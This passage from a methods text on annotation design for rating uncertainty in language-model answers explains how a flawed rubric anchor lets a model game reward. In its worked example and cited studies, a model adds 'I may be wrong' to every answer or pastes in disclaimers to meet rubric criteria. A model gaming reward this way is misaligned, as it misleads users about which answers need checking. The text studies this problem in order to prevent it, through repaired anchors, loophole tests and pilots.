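A hurried designer might have put "says that it may be wrong" beside the 5. The description is short, concrete and easy to check, and honest answers often include such a statement.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It adds "I may be wrong" to 20 answers, 12 of which are wrong. Only 8 of the other 80 are wrong, so readers can use the phrase to decide which answers to check. Annotators then use the flawed anchor, and when two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the phrase wins 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap in reward is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. Adding the phrase raises the reward by that much on every answer, so the model learns to add it to all 100. Twenty answers are still wrong, but readers can no longer use the phrase to decide which ones to check.

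The same thing can happen with criteria already in use. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a criterion that an answer should advise the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can meet by pasting in a disclaimer. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. After a model was trained on medical questions with a strong judge, three judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The study can't prove that the criteria caused the decline, but it suggests that a more capable judge won't make up for a badly chosen criterion.

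Counting hedges wouldn't expose the problem either. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test in which a well-calibrated model should hedge on at least 67% of contested topics. A model that hedges every answer would pass, and only a matching test on settled topics could detect the excess hedging. Appraisal has a similar weakness. The National Research Council cites evidence that countable measures make raters give too much weight to concrete results and too little to what is hard to count.

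The repair is to replace the phrase with the quality it was supposed to indicate, "every claim sounds as certain as it is":

| Answer | Flawed anchor | Repaired anchor |
|---|---|---|
| States a safe claim plainly | Misses the 5 | 5 |
| States a safe claim, then adds "I may be wrong" | 5 | 3 |
| States a safe claim plainly and calls a doubtful one doubtful | Misses the 5 | 5 |

(The 3 assumes that the phrase makes the claim sound likely instead of safe. If readers take it as stronger doubt, the answer gets a 2.)

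Before collecting any reward data, the developer should test the whole form for such loopholes. The developer can take 50 answers with expert scores and make three altered copies of each: one with a stock phrase of doubt, one with the same content as a bulleted list, and one padded with words that add no new claims. Different annotators then score the originals and the copies. If the form works as intended, lists and padding will leave the average score unchanged, and the phrase of doubt will lower the scores of answers whose claims are safe. With four independent scores per answer and a standard deviation of one point, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for making repairs at this stage because most existing remedies act only once the model is training.

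### Scores, comparisons and separate dimensions

Annotators should see two answers to the same prompt, score each on the five-point scale, and pick the better one only if the scores tie. HelpSteer2-Preference found that reward models trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, and that models trained on both did best. Scores also show whether both answers were overconfident, which a comparison doesn't.

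Each annotator should rate a whole batch on uncertainty alone. This recommendation is an inference, because separate calls reduced halo in LLM judges but nobody has shown the same for people rating model answers. It is safest to have different people, who don't see the card, rate correctness. That costs more, because two people have to read every answer.

### Training with reference examples

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people vary substantially in how much uncertainty they perceive in the same hedge. One annotator may read "I think" as near certainty and another as even odds, and no anchor on the rating form can resolve that difference.

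A panel of experts therefore scores 40 reference examples. Annotators practise on 20 and see the panel's score after each, as in frame-of-reference training. The other 20 appear unannounced in their later work. The practice set should include many different hedges, or annotators will learn a list of phrases instead of a standard.

Phillips and colleagues report agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.47 to 0.56 without calibration sessions and 0.72 to 0.87 with them. These figures don't come from a randomised comparison. They also measure only agreement, so the 20 unannounced examples are still needed to check accuracy.

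### Overlapping the assignments

An annotator's severity cancels out when both answers in a pair were scored by that annotator, but the developer has to estimate it before pooling scores from different annotators or keeping only answers above a set score.

In this example, three annotators score four answers. Compared with Ana, Ben is one point stricter and Chloe is one point more lenient, but the developer doesn't know that yet.

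| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Raw average | Adjusted to Ana's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | | | 4 | 4 |
| Answer 2 | 4 | 3 | | 3.5 | 4 |
| Answer 3 | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer 4 | | | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both scored answer 2, and Ben scored it one point lower. Ben and Chloe both scored answer 3, and Chloe scored it two points higher. Chloe is therefore one point more lenient than Ana, although the two never scored the same answer. Adding one to Ben's scores and subtracting one from Chloe's gives the last column. Answer 4 ranks above answer 2 on the raw averages and below it after the adjustment.

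The chain is fragile because each link depends on one answer. If Ben had carelessly given answer 2 a score of 2, he would look two points stricter than Ana, and Chloe would look exactly as strict as Ana. Answer 4 would then stay at 4 and tie with answer 2. The method also can't show whether Ana herself is too strict. She has to score some reference examples to check that.

Real projects need more overlap and a many-facet Rasch model in place of the subtraction. Sachdeva and Boudol used hate speech data with 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, and its scale was built around a reference set of 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each. In this design, the 20 unannounced reference examples can serve as the reference set, since everyone scores them. If the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 20 examples give each annotator's estimated severity a standard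 error of 0.8 / √20, or about 0.18 points. Two annotators should also score each ordinary answer, with the pairings rotated.

The Army project rotated incidents among judges so that each incident would get about the same number of judgements, but it originally divided the judges into three groups with no incidents in common. This plan is best avoided, because nobody can tell a strict group from a group that got worse incidents.

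### A pilot to test the wording

The pilot compares two forms that differ only in the top anchor. Beside the 5, one form has "says that it may be wrong" and the other has the repaired wording. The difference is deliberately large, so if it doesn't affect the trained model, finer changes in wording are unlikely to matter.

Five experts first score 200 pairs of answers. They use the definition and the card but neither set of anchors, because using one set would make their scores match that form by design. In 100 of the pairs, the trap pairs, one answer contains a stock phrase of doubt and the experts prefer the other. The developer then assigns annotators to a form at random and gives both groups the same training on the dimension, in which no example mentions the phrase.

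The main outcome is how often annotators agree with the experts on the trap pairs. Suppose they do so 70% of the time with the repaired anchor and 60% with the flawed one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements per form is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Judgements by the same person are not independent. If each annotator judges 20 trap pairs, and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number has to rise by a factor of:

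1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

That makes about 1,024 judgements, or 52 annotators per form and 104 in total. The correlation is a guess, and if it is 0.2, each form needs 85 annotators. The calculation also assumes that both groups see the same trap pairs and that the wording affects most of those pairs similarly.

Each annotator also scores 20 of the other expert-scored pairs and 60 pairs for training. At three minutes a pair, 104 annotators would need about 520 hours in total. Each form supplies 3,120 judgements to train a reward model. In about a third of the training pairs, only one answer should contain a stock phrase of doubt, because a reward model can learn how the phrase affects ratings only from such pairs.

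The developer trains a reward model on each set of scores, uses each reward model to train a language model, and compares:

| Stage | Outcome | Expected with the flawed anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Agreement with experts on trap pairs | Lower |
| Reward model | Change in reward when "I may be wrong" is added to a new answer | Higher |
| Language model | Share of answers with a stock phrase of doubt | Higher |
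| Language model | How much more often hedged claims are wrong than plain ones | Smaller difference |
| Readers | Points in a game of relying on answers or looking them up | Fewer |

The readers' game comes from Zhou and colleagues. A player gains a point for relying on a right answer, loses a point for relying on a wrong one, and gets nothing for looking the answer up. Players' points are the most useful outcome for judging the scale itself because they don't depend on either form or on the experts' scores.

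It would also help to measure the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score on unfamiliar prompts, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. A gap that widens during training would suggest that the model is exploiting the scale. Another useful comparison is with the training described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which uses no annotators and rewards a model for right answers and for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. If that training produces equally useful hedging, the developer may not need this scale for questions with known answers.

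As a baseline, the developer should also split each group of annotators in half at random, train a reward model on each half, and repeat the training with several random seeds. The wording matters only if models trained on data from different forms differ clearly more than models trained on two halves of the same group.
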